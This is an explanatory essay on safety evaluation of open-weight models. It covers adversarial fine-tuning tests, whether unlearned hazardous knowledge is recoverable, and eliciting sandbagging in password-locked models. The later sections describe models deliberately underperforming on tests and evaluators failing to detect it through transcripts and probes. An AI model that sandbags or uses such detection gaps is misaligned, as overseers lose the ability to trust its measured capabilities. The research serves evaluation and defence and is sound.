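The comparison probably overstates the added risk of gpt-oss, which is the safer error to make before a release. OpenAI worked far harder on its own model than on the others, so the rivals probably had more room to improve. But $G$ may also be an underestimate. If attackers could add ten points to $G$ by restoring the filtered biology, and only five to $R$ by fine-tuning the rival, the comparison would have understated the risk.

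The result also depended on timing, because other companies' releases reduced the risk that gpt-oss added. When OpenAI began, its main comparison was R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI says they were advanced enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art.

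Wallace and colleagues recognise a danger in this reasoning, which is that if every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, each release can look like a small step while the series reaches a dangerous level. They say developers should also consider the absolute level, and they expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. The comparison with rivals can't replace the first conclusion, so the unpublished thresholds remain a serious weakness.

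### Practice in 2026

More than a year later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) described this kind of test, worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning, as a necessary step before releasing weights. It also recommends that developers consider changes that OpenAI's test did not cover, such as editing a model's weights directly or merging it with another model.

OpenAI relied on its worst-case estimate for gpt-oss again in October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* justifies this on the grounds that the company made the models by fine-tuning gpt-oss without adding any biology or cybersecurity data. That seems reasonable, because an attacker who had gpt-oss could have done similar training. The new weights therefore probably gave attackers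 little that the original estimate had not covered.

Meta took a different approach with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model it released in August 2026. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists the full weights as suitable for fine-tuning but describes no test of a fine-tuned version. Meta compared the model's biology and chemistry scores with those of other open-weight models and judged it unlikely to enable new threats. For cybersecurity, Meta inferred a rating of moderate risk or lower because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark, an earlier Meta model with that rating. This inference holds for Glimmer as released, but it extends to a fine-tuned Glimmer only if Muse Spark's rating already allowed for what fine-tuning could add.

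Comparing unmodified models with each other avoids the mismatch in OpenAI's comparison, but it gives the right answer only if fine-tuning would improve all the models by about the same amount. Nobody can tell from the released versions whether it would. The gap between models also varied by test. Glimmer nearly matched Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, on ProtocolQA (80.2% versus 81.9%) but scored well below it on a virology test (37.0% versus 48.0%).

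When Meta tested an earlier open-weight coding model, it left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption may be fair for intensive RL, but it is a poor reason to ignore refusal removal, which takes little expertise and which other people may already have done. A developer could fine-tune its model this way without publishing the results, so a model card that mentions no such test does not prove that none was run.

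Outside evaluators have mostly reported on models as released. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It estimated that they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, AISI repeated the request.

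AISI says it probably underestimates the open models slightly because it did not pursue specific elicitation. OpenAI's results give some support to "slightly", since MFT added little to gpt-oss in cybersecurity. But gpt-oss had already been trained extensively for long tasks, and a model with less of this training might improve more. AISI also says it can't tell whether the models stalled on its cyber range because they lacked cybersecurity skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. If the problem was sustaining a plan, better scaffolding might raise the scores. AISI presents the gap as time for defenders to prepare, so any underestimate of the open models would mean defenders have less time than the measured gap.

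Later that month AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3. They published their assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) on 23 July, a few days before the planned release of the weights. They switched off the safeguards around the American closed models to measure maximum capability, but they don't describe any fine-tuning of Kimi K3. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks, so anti-refusal training would probably have added little, but the assessment doesn't show how much training on cybersecurity could add.

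On a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. For an attacker who can retry, that one success may matter more than the average. If the true success rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

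The network had no active defenders and differs from the ranges on which every model in OpenAI's 2025 study scored zero, so the results are not directly comparable. Even so, when a model fails every attempt by a wide margin, an evaluator can miss a modest gain from fine-tuning and still reach the right conclusion. If a model already succeeds one time in ten, the same gain could make it succeed reliably.

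## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is still in the weights

OpenAI kept some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, but a model that goes through unlearning has already learned the material. Its score on questions about that material falls whether unlearning deletes the knowledge or only makes it harder to reach.

### Removing information and making it harder to reach

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Their example compares our world, where the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, with a hypothetical one where it was founded in 1949 and the training text says so. A developer in each world trains a model and then runs the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure removed the fact, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. The weights would still differ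 because training involves chance, but the differences would be unrelated to the year.

In symbols, let $Y$ be the right answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps in guessing another. The definition covers only questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge. Anyone who knows what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago.

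Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, because that would mean training it again in many alternative worlds. A model's outputs are also a poor guide. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean text and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages, until the two gave almost the same outputs. The bilingual model seemed to have forgotten Korean, but when the researchers trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model. The same happened with multiplication and division in models trained on arithmetic.

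### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Lee and colleagues could judge the speed of relearning because they had the English-only model for comparison. An evaluator of a real model rarely has one. Without it, nobody can say whether recovery in 50 steps of training is fast enough to show that the knowledge was hidden. Deeb and Roger designed a test that does not depend on speed:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that someone who knew all but one of them could not guess the last.
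2. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Run the unlearning procedure on both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T only.
5. Test it on V.

Suppose T includes the year Pac-Man came out (1980) and V includes the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain (1975). Learning the first date doesn't help a model infer the second. If the retrained model does well on V, the answers must have been in its weights already, because the retraining didn't supply them.

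Retraining on T can still help with V because the developer unlearned both sets together. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to answer such questions badly, training it to answer the questions in T can undo that tendency for V too.

This test depends on the facts being independent of each other. To check that, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. The best accuracy on the held-out birth years was 31.2% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. Some of that excess probably comes from picking the best of many training runs, so retraining on T had taught the model little or nothing about V.

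### What came back

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The facts came from three sources: the dates of twentieth-century events; MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions; and WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Many WMDP questions overlap, so Deeb and Roger filtered its biology and cybersecurity sections from 3,260 questions to 785. From each source they used 628 facts for T and 157 for V. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because unlearning should remove a fact however it is worded.

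Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference makes text on the unwanted subject less likely and other text more likely. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted subject while holding them steady elsewhere. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They limited the strength of each method so that the model's accuracy fell by no more than 5% on material it should keep.

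They summarise the results as a *recovery rate*, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. Giving the original model the same retraining matters because practice with the question format could raise any model's score. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three sources and all three methods.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they had to preserve the model's other abilities. They applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, but retraining still restored most of the accuracy on the forgotten dates.

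Deeb and Roger also built a harder case, in which a model had to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. They first taught the model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning using only the second half, so the knowledge should have stayed in the weights. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. They acknowledge that their test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, since undoing the hiding for T would then not undo it for V.

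The results were different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned only through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, likewise describes fine-tuned knowledge as easier to control than knowledge from pre-training.

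This is a problem for popular benchmarks such as TOFU, which test whether developers can remove invented facts that a model learned through fine-tuning. A method can do well on them and still fail to remove what a model learned about viruses in pre-training. Deeb and Roger had only one dataset of this kind, though. In an earlier version, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer's question led them to fix the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of it for two of the methods.

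### Reading a recovery rate against chance

A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so a recovery rate of 35% does not mean that a third of the knowledge survived. If the original model scores 75% after retraining and the unlearned model can only guess, the recovery rate is 25/75, or 33%. If the original scores 50%, complete removal gives a rate of 50%. Rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

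Subtracting chance from both scores solves this. Write $A_u$ and $A_o$ for the accuracy of the unlearned and original models after retraining, and $c$ for chance. The corrected rate is

$$R_c = \frac{A_u - c}{A_o - c},$$

which is zero when the unlearned model only guesses and one when it matches the original. The invented model from the start rose from 29% to 52% after fine-tuning. If an earlier copy of it scored 75% after the same training, the ordinary recovery rate would be 69% and the corrected rate 54%.

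Even after the correction, most of the knowledge is recoverable with the methods that Deeb and Roger tested. A recovery rate of 88% becomes 82% if the original score was 75%, and 76% if it was 50%. The correction matters more for the birthdays. If the original model knew them almost perfectly, a recovery rate of 35% means an accuracy of about 35%, close to the 31.2% of a model that had never seen them, so the two methods may have removed nearly all of that knowledge.

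Sampling error also limits the precision of these rates. With 157 held-out questions and two random choices of V, an accuracy can be off by about 5.5 percentage points either way.

### How much more tampering recovers than prompting

Che and colleagues measured how much of the lost knowledge each of 11 attacks could restore in 65 models. The models were eight checkpoints from each of eight unlearning methods, plus one model that other researchers had published. All the methods aimed to remove the biology in WMDP. The five prompt-based attacks included a hand-written preamble claiming that experts had verified the answers, and automated searches for strings of tokens that raise the score. The six tampering attacks altered activations, deleted some of the weights or fine-tuned the model.

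For each method, the table shows the checkpoint that best combined a low biology score with general ability. The original model scored 0.70 on biology, and guessing gives 0.25. The share of the loss recovered is the gain from the attack divided by the drop from unlearning. For RMU, the best prompt attack recovered (0.34 − 0.26)/(0.70 − 0.26), or 18%. Fluency is the score on MT-Bench, a test of long written answers. The original model scored 0.78 on it.

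| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering | Loss recovered by prompting | Loss recovered by tampering | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 4% | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 18% | 70% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 18% | 84% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2% | 88% | 0.71 |
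| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 30% | 102% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5% | 91% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% | 19% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 3% | 85% | 0.78 |

RR had the best balance of forgetting and general ability. Prompts recovered only 5% of the lost performance, so someone who tested it only with prompts would have had good reason to think the knowledge was gone, but tampering recovered 91%. Prompting was also a poor guide to which methods would resist tampering, since prompts recovered more from RMU than from RepNoise, but tampering recovered less.

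TAR is the only method that largely resisted fine-tuning. It trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, but the model lost basic fluency in training, so few people would want to use it. This damage alone does not explain TAR's resistance, because gradient difference damaged fluency just as badly and fine-tuning still recovered 93% of the lost knowledge. Deeb and Roger add that TAR's developers found it vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights.

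Recovery took very little training. Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The main finding doesn't depend on those longer runs, because a single step on 64 texts from non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Other researchers report similarly fast recovery. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on five samples of material the model was supposed to keep raised an RMU model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. According to *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), Bakman and colleagues have since recovered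 forgotten knowledge with a single fine-tuning step.

### Fine-tuning as an estimate of prompts nobody has tried

Che and colleagues used their prompt attacks as stand-ins for future ones and checked whether the estimate from fine-tuning was at least as high as the attacks' actual success rate. It nearly always was. They call such an estimate conservative, meaning it is more likely to overstate the danger from prompts than understate it.

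This regularity is empirical and may not hold for the next attack. The attacks used as stand-ins for unforeseen ones may also resemble one another more than they resemble a new attack. The results of the two most effective prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.88, and Che and colleagues caution that real unforeseen attacks may not be so similar.

Repeating the work on nine models trained to refuse or comply with harmful requests gave a less reassuring result. Fine-tuning again usually outdid ordinary prompt attacks, but it did not tend to outdo Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. All the models in the study were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

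Four of the eight biology fine-tuning runs used the kind of hazardous papers that the unlearning had targeted, and the other four used ordinary biology papers. Training on hazardous papers could teach the model some of the answers, so the runs on ordinary biology are better evidence about whether unlearning deleted the knowledge.

A cautious estimate from one test may not hold on another. Scores on the UK AI Security Institute's own benchmark of biological capabilities correlated with WMDP scores (0.64). After Che and colleagues accounted for that correlation, success in tampering on WMDP was mostly a weak predictor of scores on the Institute's benchmark.

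### What else can raise the score after retraining

Feng and colleagues question whether recovery tests show that knowledge survived unlearning. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions about the other authors, whom it could not have known. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations in the questions. For instance, right answers might differ in style from wrong ones, so a model could learn to spot them without knowing anything about the author.

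Deeb and Roger's control experiment guards against this, but they ran it only on the birthdays dataset, and their 88% figure comes from the other datasets. The control is hard to run on those because it needs a model that was never trained on the facts they cover, such as facts about the king of Spain. Still, when a handful of samples or a single training step restores nearly the whole score, the fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the model those facts. Teaching is a more plausible explanation when the gain is small or the training is long.

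*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. It compared the unlearned model with one retrained without the facts, and the retrained model also recovered some of them after the same fine-tuning. Without that comparison, an evaluator would have attributed all the recovery to failed unlearning.

How much knowledge fine-tuning appears to recover also depends on how the tester scores answers. A tester can score a multiple-choice question by whether the model gives the highest probability to the correct letter or to the correct answer text. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought unlearned models back to their original accuracy under letter scoring, but often not under text scoring. Deeb and Roger also used multiple-choice questions, so their result may overstate how well the models could write out the same facts without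 answer choices, which is what an attacker who wants instructions would need.

Optimised prompts can also carry information of their own. Łucki and colleagues used a string of 100 tokens to raise a model's accuracy to about 55% on WMDP's biology questions. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, since each token is chosen from roughly 32,000 options. Storing the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions would take about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore in principle have supplied the answers itself, but the calculation doesn't show that it did, particularly as the search for the string used fewer than ten questions.

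Some evidence comes from tests that leave the unlearned weights unchanged, which avoids the risk of reteaching the knowledge through fine-tuning. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared which words in a question most influenced a model's answer before and after unlearning. One model had correctly said that health workers in Scotland accepted a pay rise of 6.5%. After unlearning, it said 7%, and words such as "rise" and "Scotland" had lost their influence. When the researchers added an instruction to focus on the important words, much of the forgotten knowledge came back, across six unlearning methods and three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. But they needed the original model to find those words, and they tried several sets of words per question, which gives a model more chances to guess correctly on a multiple-choice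 test.

An evaluator can also look for the knowledge in the model's activations. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) used a simple linear method to decode information about forgotten data from activations. Models that retained more of this information tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the data. Failing to find the knowledge this way is weaker evidence than finding it. Deeb and Roger point out that such probes do poorly on RMU models, even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

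### Whether newer methods remove more

Recent work offers some explanations for why recovery is so quick. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies small, readable networks and finds that fine-tuning on unrelated material mostly moved the weights back along the direction in which the erasure had pushed them. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that existing methods mainly change the dominant components of a language model's internal representations, and that relearning easily reverses those changes. They report that their own method, which targets the minor components, resists relearning substantially better. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests that syntax plays a role, which would help explain why harmless text on other subjects can bring forgotten content back.

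Several groups claim that their methods resist relearning better, but the claims are often narrower than they sound. *DurableUn* (2026) reports accuracy on forgotten material before and after 50 steps of training on unrelated instructions. Accuracy rose from 0.028 to 0.436 with gradient ascent, a simple older method, but fell from 0.040 to zero with the paper's own method. At what seems to be the same setting, the paper gives an accuracy of only 0.045 on the material the model should have kept. If the setting is the same, the method resisted relearning by ruining the model, much as TAR did.

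*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes an unlearning method called JensUn++. Models treated with it did not relearn the forgotten material when the researchers fine-tuned them on material they were meant to keep. This is a mild test, because an attacker could also train on part of the forgotten material, as Deeb and Roger did. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its new method is less effective when someone fine-tunes on the forgotten material itself. *TamperBench* (2026) found current defences largely unsuccessful across 21 open-weight models and nine attacks.

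Lee and colleagues take the more drastic step of training a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of a model that has undergone ordinary unlearning. Hidden knowledge has little effect on those outputs, so little of it should pass to the new network. In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, the new networks relearned the material far more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen it.

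Training a new network takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one. They scaled its weights down and added random noise, then trained it to imitate the undamaged version. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, it was as resistant as a model retrained on filtered data and needed 60–80% as much computing. On WMDP, with Google's Gemma-2-2B, the technique slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues think they trained too little to repair the damage, as they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

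Even perfect removal would not guarantee slow relearning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, describe a model whose final layer gives the same output for every input. Its output contains no information about the right answer, but the earlier layers still compute useful features of the input. An attacker with labelled examples can restore the ability in one step, because the examples supply the answers and the model already computes the features. This matters most for skills, such as sorting inputs into categories, because each labelled example helps the model with others. To restore independent facts, the attacker would have to supply each one.

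Slow relearning does not prove removal either. Rosati and colleagues took a model that still had its hazardous biology knowledge and rescaled some of its weights without changing any of its answers. Fine-tuning then typically needed 225 updates instead of 125 to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions. They use the same effect to dispute claims that filtering knowledge out of the training data makes a model resistant to learning it later. An evaluator who sees slow recovery should therefore try rescaling the weights or using a different training method before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

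## Fine-tuning a model that may be underperforming on purpose

A developer that has used unlearning knows which material it tried to remove, so an evaluator can retrain the model on part of that material and test it on the rest. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging may have no known material to divide this way, and has only a low score without knowing whether the model is hiding anything.

Fine-tuning may help because the evaluator doesn't need to know why the model's score is low. If a model can answer a question correctly but gives a wrong answer, a small change to its weights may be enough to make it give the right one. If it lacks the knowledge, a few demonstrations on other questions can't supply much of it. This is plausible, but researchers need models whose real ability they already know to check it.

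### Models with a known hidden ability

If an evaluator fine-tunes an ordinary model and its score rises from 29% to 52%, nobody can tell whether the training brought out everything the model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues avoid this problem by using password-locked models, which imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains the password. The researchers can measure the hidden ability directly with the password, then try to recover it by fine-tuning without the password and compare the two scores.

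Write $A_0$ for the locked model's score without the password, $A_p$ for its score with the password, and $A_f$ for its score after fine-tuning, again without the password. The share of the hidden performance that the training recovered is

$$E = \frac{A_f - A_0}{A_p - A_0}.$$

If a model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it and 52% after fine-tuning, $E$ is 80%. Removing the lock alone can raise the score only to 60%, but a long training run could also teach the model something new and push $E$ above 100%.

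The comparison would be misleading if the password itself helped with the task. Taylor and colleagues, who used similar models in their auditing game, did not allow passwords that gave any information about how to solve the task. They also required each sandbagging model to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, with the difference significant on 100 questions under McNemar's test.

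McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the result changed. If the password turns 12 wrong answers right and 2 right answers wrong, the ten-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. If it turns 30 wrong answers right and 20 right answers wrong, the gain is the same but could easily be due to chance. An evaluator can use the same test to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, as long as both versions answer the same questions.

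### How many demonstrations, and how good

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on five tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions, explaining what is wrong with code, and a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Most of the models had about seven billion parameters. The researchers used different problems for locking, unlocking and testing the models, so a model could not score well by memorising answers from its training.

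On the tasks with long answers, a single high-quality demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, needed a few hundred. The researchers suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer is less informative than a full response and easier to memorise. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits of information, whereas a page of code has hundreds of tokens, all reflecting a serious attempt at the problem. They also found that training worked best when it repeated the same demonstrations many times.

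The difference matters when testing for dangerous capabilities because WMDP and many similar tests are multiple-choice. An evaluator who trains the model on five answer letters and gives up after seeing no change may have stopped far too early.

When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older model that often gets these problems wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their password scores, no matter how many answers the researchers used. The locked models probably could not fully imitate the weaker model's mistakes, so some of their own ability came through. An evaluator who saw the scores level off might easily conclude that the models had reached the limit of their ability, when the poor demonstrations were holding them back.

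Greenblatt and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic tried to elicit dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. They say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such evaluations. The method might have missed capabilities that Claude 3 was hiding, but the result doesn't show that it was hiding any.

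Even correct demonstrations can fall short if the model can't imitate them well. On the code-explanation task, a model trained on reference answers still scored far below its score with the password. The researchers had used RL to build the hidden ability for this task, and the resulting performance was better than a model could reach by copying the reference answers. They also tried training on answers from the strong model that the locked model imitates when it sees the password. With those answers, the locked model recovered nearly all of its hidden performance on every task. An outside evaluator won't have that strong model. The nearest substitute is to sample many answers from the suspect model and train on the good ones, which is a simple form of RL.

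In one sanity check, the researchers trained the locked models on the same kind of poor answers that the models were already imitating. Scores should not have changed, but they rose slightly on two of the four tasks. So a small gain after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the demonstrations were any good.

### Whether unlocking one task unlocks others

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only part of what the test covers. For example, it is much easier to find experts who will write answers about harmless laboratory work than about growing dangerous viruses. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and tested the model on the other domains too.

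In mathematics, training on one topic or one level of difficulty recovered as much performance as training on the full range. When a model had a lock on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one task also improved the other. Results on MMLU were good overall but varied with the training subject. Training on one domain even unlocked others that had different passwords, but these locks were weaker. Compared with single-password models, these models performed better without the password and worse with it, so there was less hidden performance to recover.

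In all these cases, the researchers trained the model on a domain they had locked. Training on a domain outside the lock was not very effective. The researchers say the lock had generalised to such domains, so the model could perform badly there too. An evaluator who trains the model on a convenient neighbouring task may not remove its underperformance on the dangerous task.

### When nobody can write good answers

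Sometimes no one can demonstrate a task well, but people or a program can still tell whether an attempt succeeded. This will become more common if models become more capable than the people who write the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues tested several forms of RL for this situation, scoring each attempt 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.

In one of them, called expert iteration, the model attempts 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tune it on the 64 best answers. They repeat this with the updated model for 50 rounds. Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanations, but only if the locked model's initial attempts were good enough. RL did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that almost never found a right answer. When a locked model imitated random text, RL had no good answers to reinforce.

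The model's initial success rate matters a great deal. If 10% of attempts succeed, a round of 640 attempts produces 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, a round produces about six, and randomly chosen failures fill the other 58 places. At 0.01%, all 32,000 attempts in the 50 rounds would produce about three correct answers if the success rate never improved.

Before starting RL, an evaluator can estimate the model's success rate from a trial batch, but a batch with no successes doesn't rule out RL working. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, which might be enough for RL to work. But a model that recognised the training could keep the rate near zero by withholding its good attempts.

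Poor demonstrations are more useful when combined with RL than they are alone. Combining RL with fine-tuning on demonstrations of intermediate quality often reached a high score in fewer steps than using RL directly. This makes sense because the demonstrations can raise the success rate enough to give RL good attempts to reinforce. RL can then improve the model beyond the quality of the demonstrations, since it reinforces any correct answer the model finds.

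RL is also easier to get wrong. The researchers had difficulty getting PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, to work. When an RL run fails, an evaluator therefore has to consider whether the run itself was the problem. Awarding partial credit sped up training somewhat but didn't significantly change the results.

### How closely a password resembles sandbagging

These results come from models that researchers built with a simple lock, and real underperformance may work differently. A password-locked model can follow a fixed rule of performing badly unless the password appears, but when a model sandbags for some other reason, whether it underperforms might depend on the context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues add that they had specifically trained the hidden ability into the model, so it may have been unusually easy to recover. They also did not try to make the lock resist fine-tuning,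 which a dishonest developer might do.

The lock may also be shallow because the researchers added it by fine-tuning a finished model. They cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes that are easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this on the toy task by training small models with the lock in place from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but the number of demonstrations was still small. It is unclear whether this result also holds for models thousands of times larger than these toy networks, which had 18 million parameters.

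In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) also tested models with hidden abilities, including a kind they had designed to be harder to unlock. Prompting was enough to reveal the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on code, only fine-tuning worked on the harder models. Prompting takes little effort, so an evaluator should still try it before training, but if it fails, that is little evidence that the model lacks the ability.

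### An auditing game with blinded evaluators

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something, which an evaluator in real life wouldn't know. Taylor and colleagues recreated this uncertainty in an auditing game with two sandbagging models and three honest ones. They didn't tell the evaluators which models were sandbagging, or on which tasks. The evaluators and the team that prepared the models each had three or four people, and a referee judged the results.

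The honest models were hard to recognise because they could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, as long as their scores stayed within five percentage points of those of the models they came from. To win outright, the evaluators had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model no more than 50%, and support their accusations with clear evidence.

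The evaluators had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without training them. They could read transcripts, try different prompts, examine the models' activations and compare the models with a weaker one that they knew was honest. They correctly identified one of the two sandbagging models, but missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. They made these mistakes mainly because they relied heavily on transcripts and prompts, and the honest models had odd habits that looked suspicious.

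The evaluators got better results by examining activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a pattern associated with deception. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also gave false alarms on honest models, in some cases because of the double negatives. The evaluators had trouble calibrating the probes and didn't know how far to trust them.

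The evaluators had done better in an earlier practice game, where the other team made little effort to fool them. Using transcripts and prompts mostly worked, although one sandbagging model went undetected. Techniques that catch poorly hidden underperformance may therefore fail when someone tries harder to hide it.

The evaluators then had another 80 person-hours with the same five models, and this time they could fine-tune them. Nobody told them how they had done so far. They could use up to 16 demonstrations of each tested task, written by Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model. This limit was meant to represent an evaluator who can get only a few human-written examples.

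A single correct demonstration of the tested task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The sandbagging model that the evaluators had missed now improved sharply, and they identified it. But some of the honest models improved too, and the evaluators still classified only two of the five correctly.

Taylor and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but five models are too few to conclude much. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. Including the practice game, the study had only ten models and one team of evaluators, and the researchers say they can't estimate how often such methods would work in general. The result for a single demonstration is more convincing, because it held for every sandbagging model and the password scores confirmed it.

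Other kinds of training did not help. Anti-refusal training unsurprisingly failed, since the models were giving wrong answers rather than refusing. Training on other evaluation tasks also failed. The models were not sandbagging on those tasks, so correct demonstrations mostly matched what they already did and left little to correct.

This fits with the spread of unlocking that Greenblatt and colleagues found, because they trained on tasks where the model was underperforming. A model that sandbags selectively can already do well on every task the evaluator happens to train on. Since the evaluator doesn't know which tasks the model is underperforming on, the safest approach is to include demonstrations of every task in the test.

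After the game, the teams worked together to see which other methods might have helped, including fuzzing, which adds random noise to a model to see whether its performance improves. Some of the methods looked promising. But by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging, and being able to check a method against the answer made it much easier to find one that worked.

### Why removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

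Detecting sandbagging is harder than removing it, because the evaluator has to explain why the score rose, not just raise it. Suppose three models each score 29%, and after the same training they score 70%, 52% and 31%. The jump to 70% looks suspicious and the rise to 31% doesn't, but the rise to 52% could mean either that the model had been holding back or that an honest model hadn't understood what kind of answer the test required.

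If fine-tuning improves an honest model's score, a test for sandbagging may raise a false alarm, but the new score is still a better estimate of capability, as long as the evaluator checks that the training didn't teach the model the answers. This is why Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use on-distribution training, meaning training on the same task they will test, as a precaution, without first having to prove that a model is sandbagging.

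Detecting sandbagging is still useful. Evidence that a model sandbagged on one task should reduce confidence in its low scores on other tasks, especially tasks that nobody has demonstrations for. If the developer caused the sandbagging, a regulator would want to know. Fine-tuning also changes only the evaluator's copy, so if the developer releases the original weights, the public gets a model that may still underperform in some situations and not in others.

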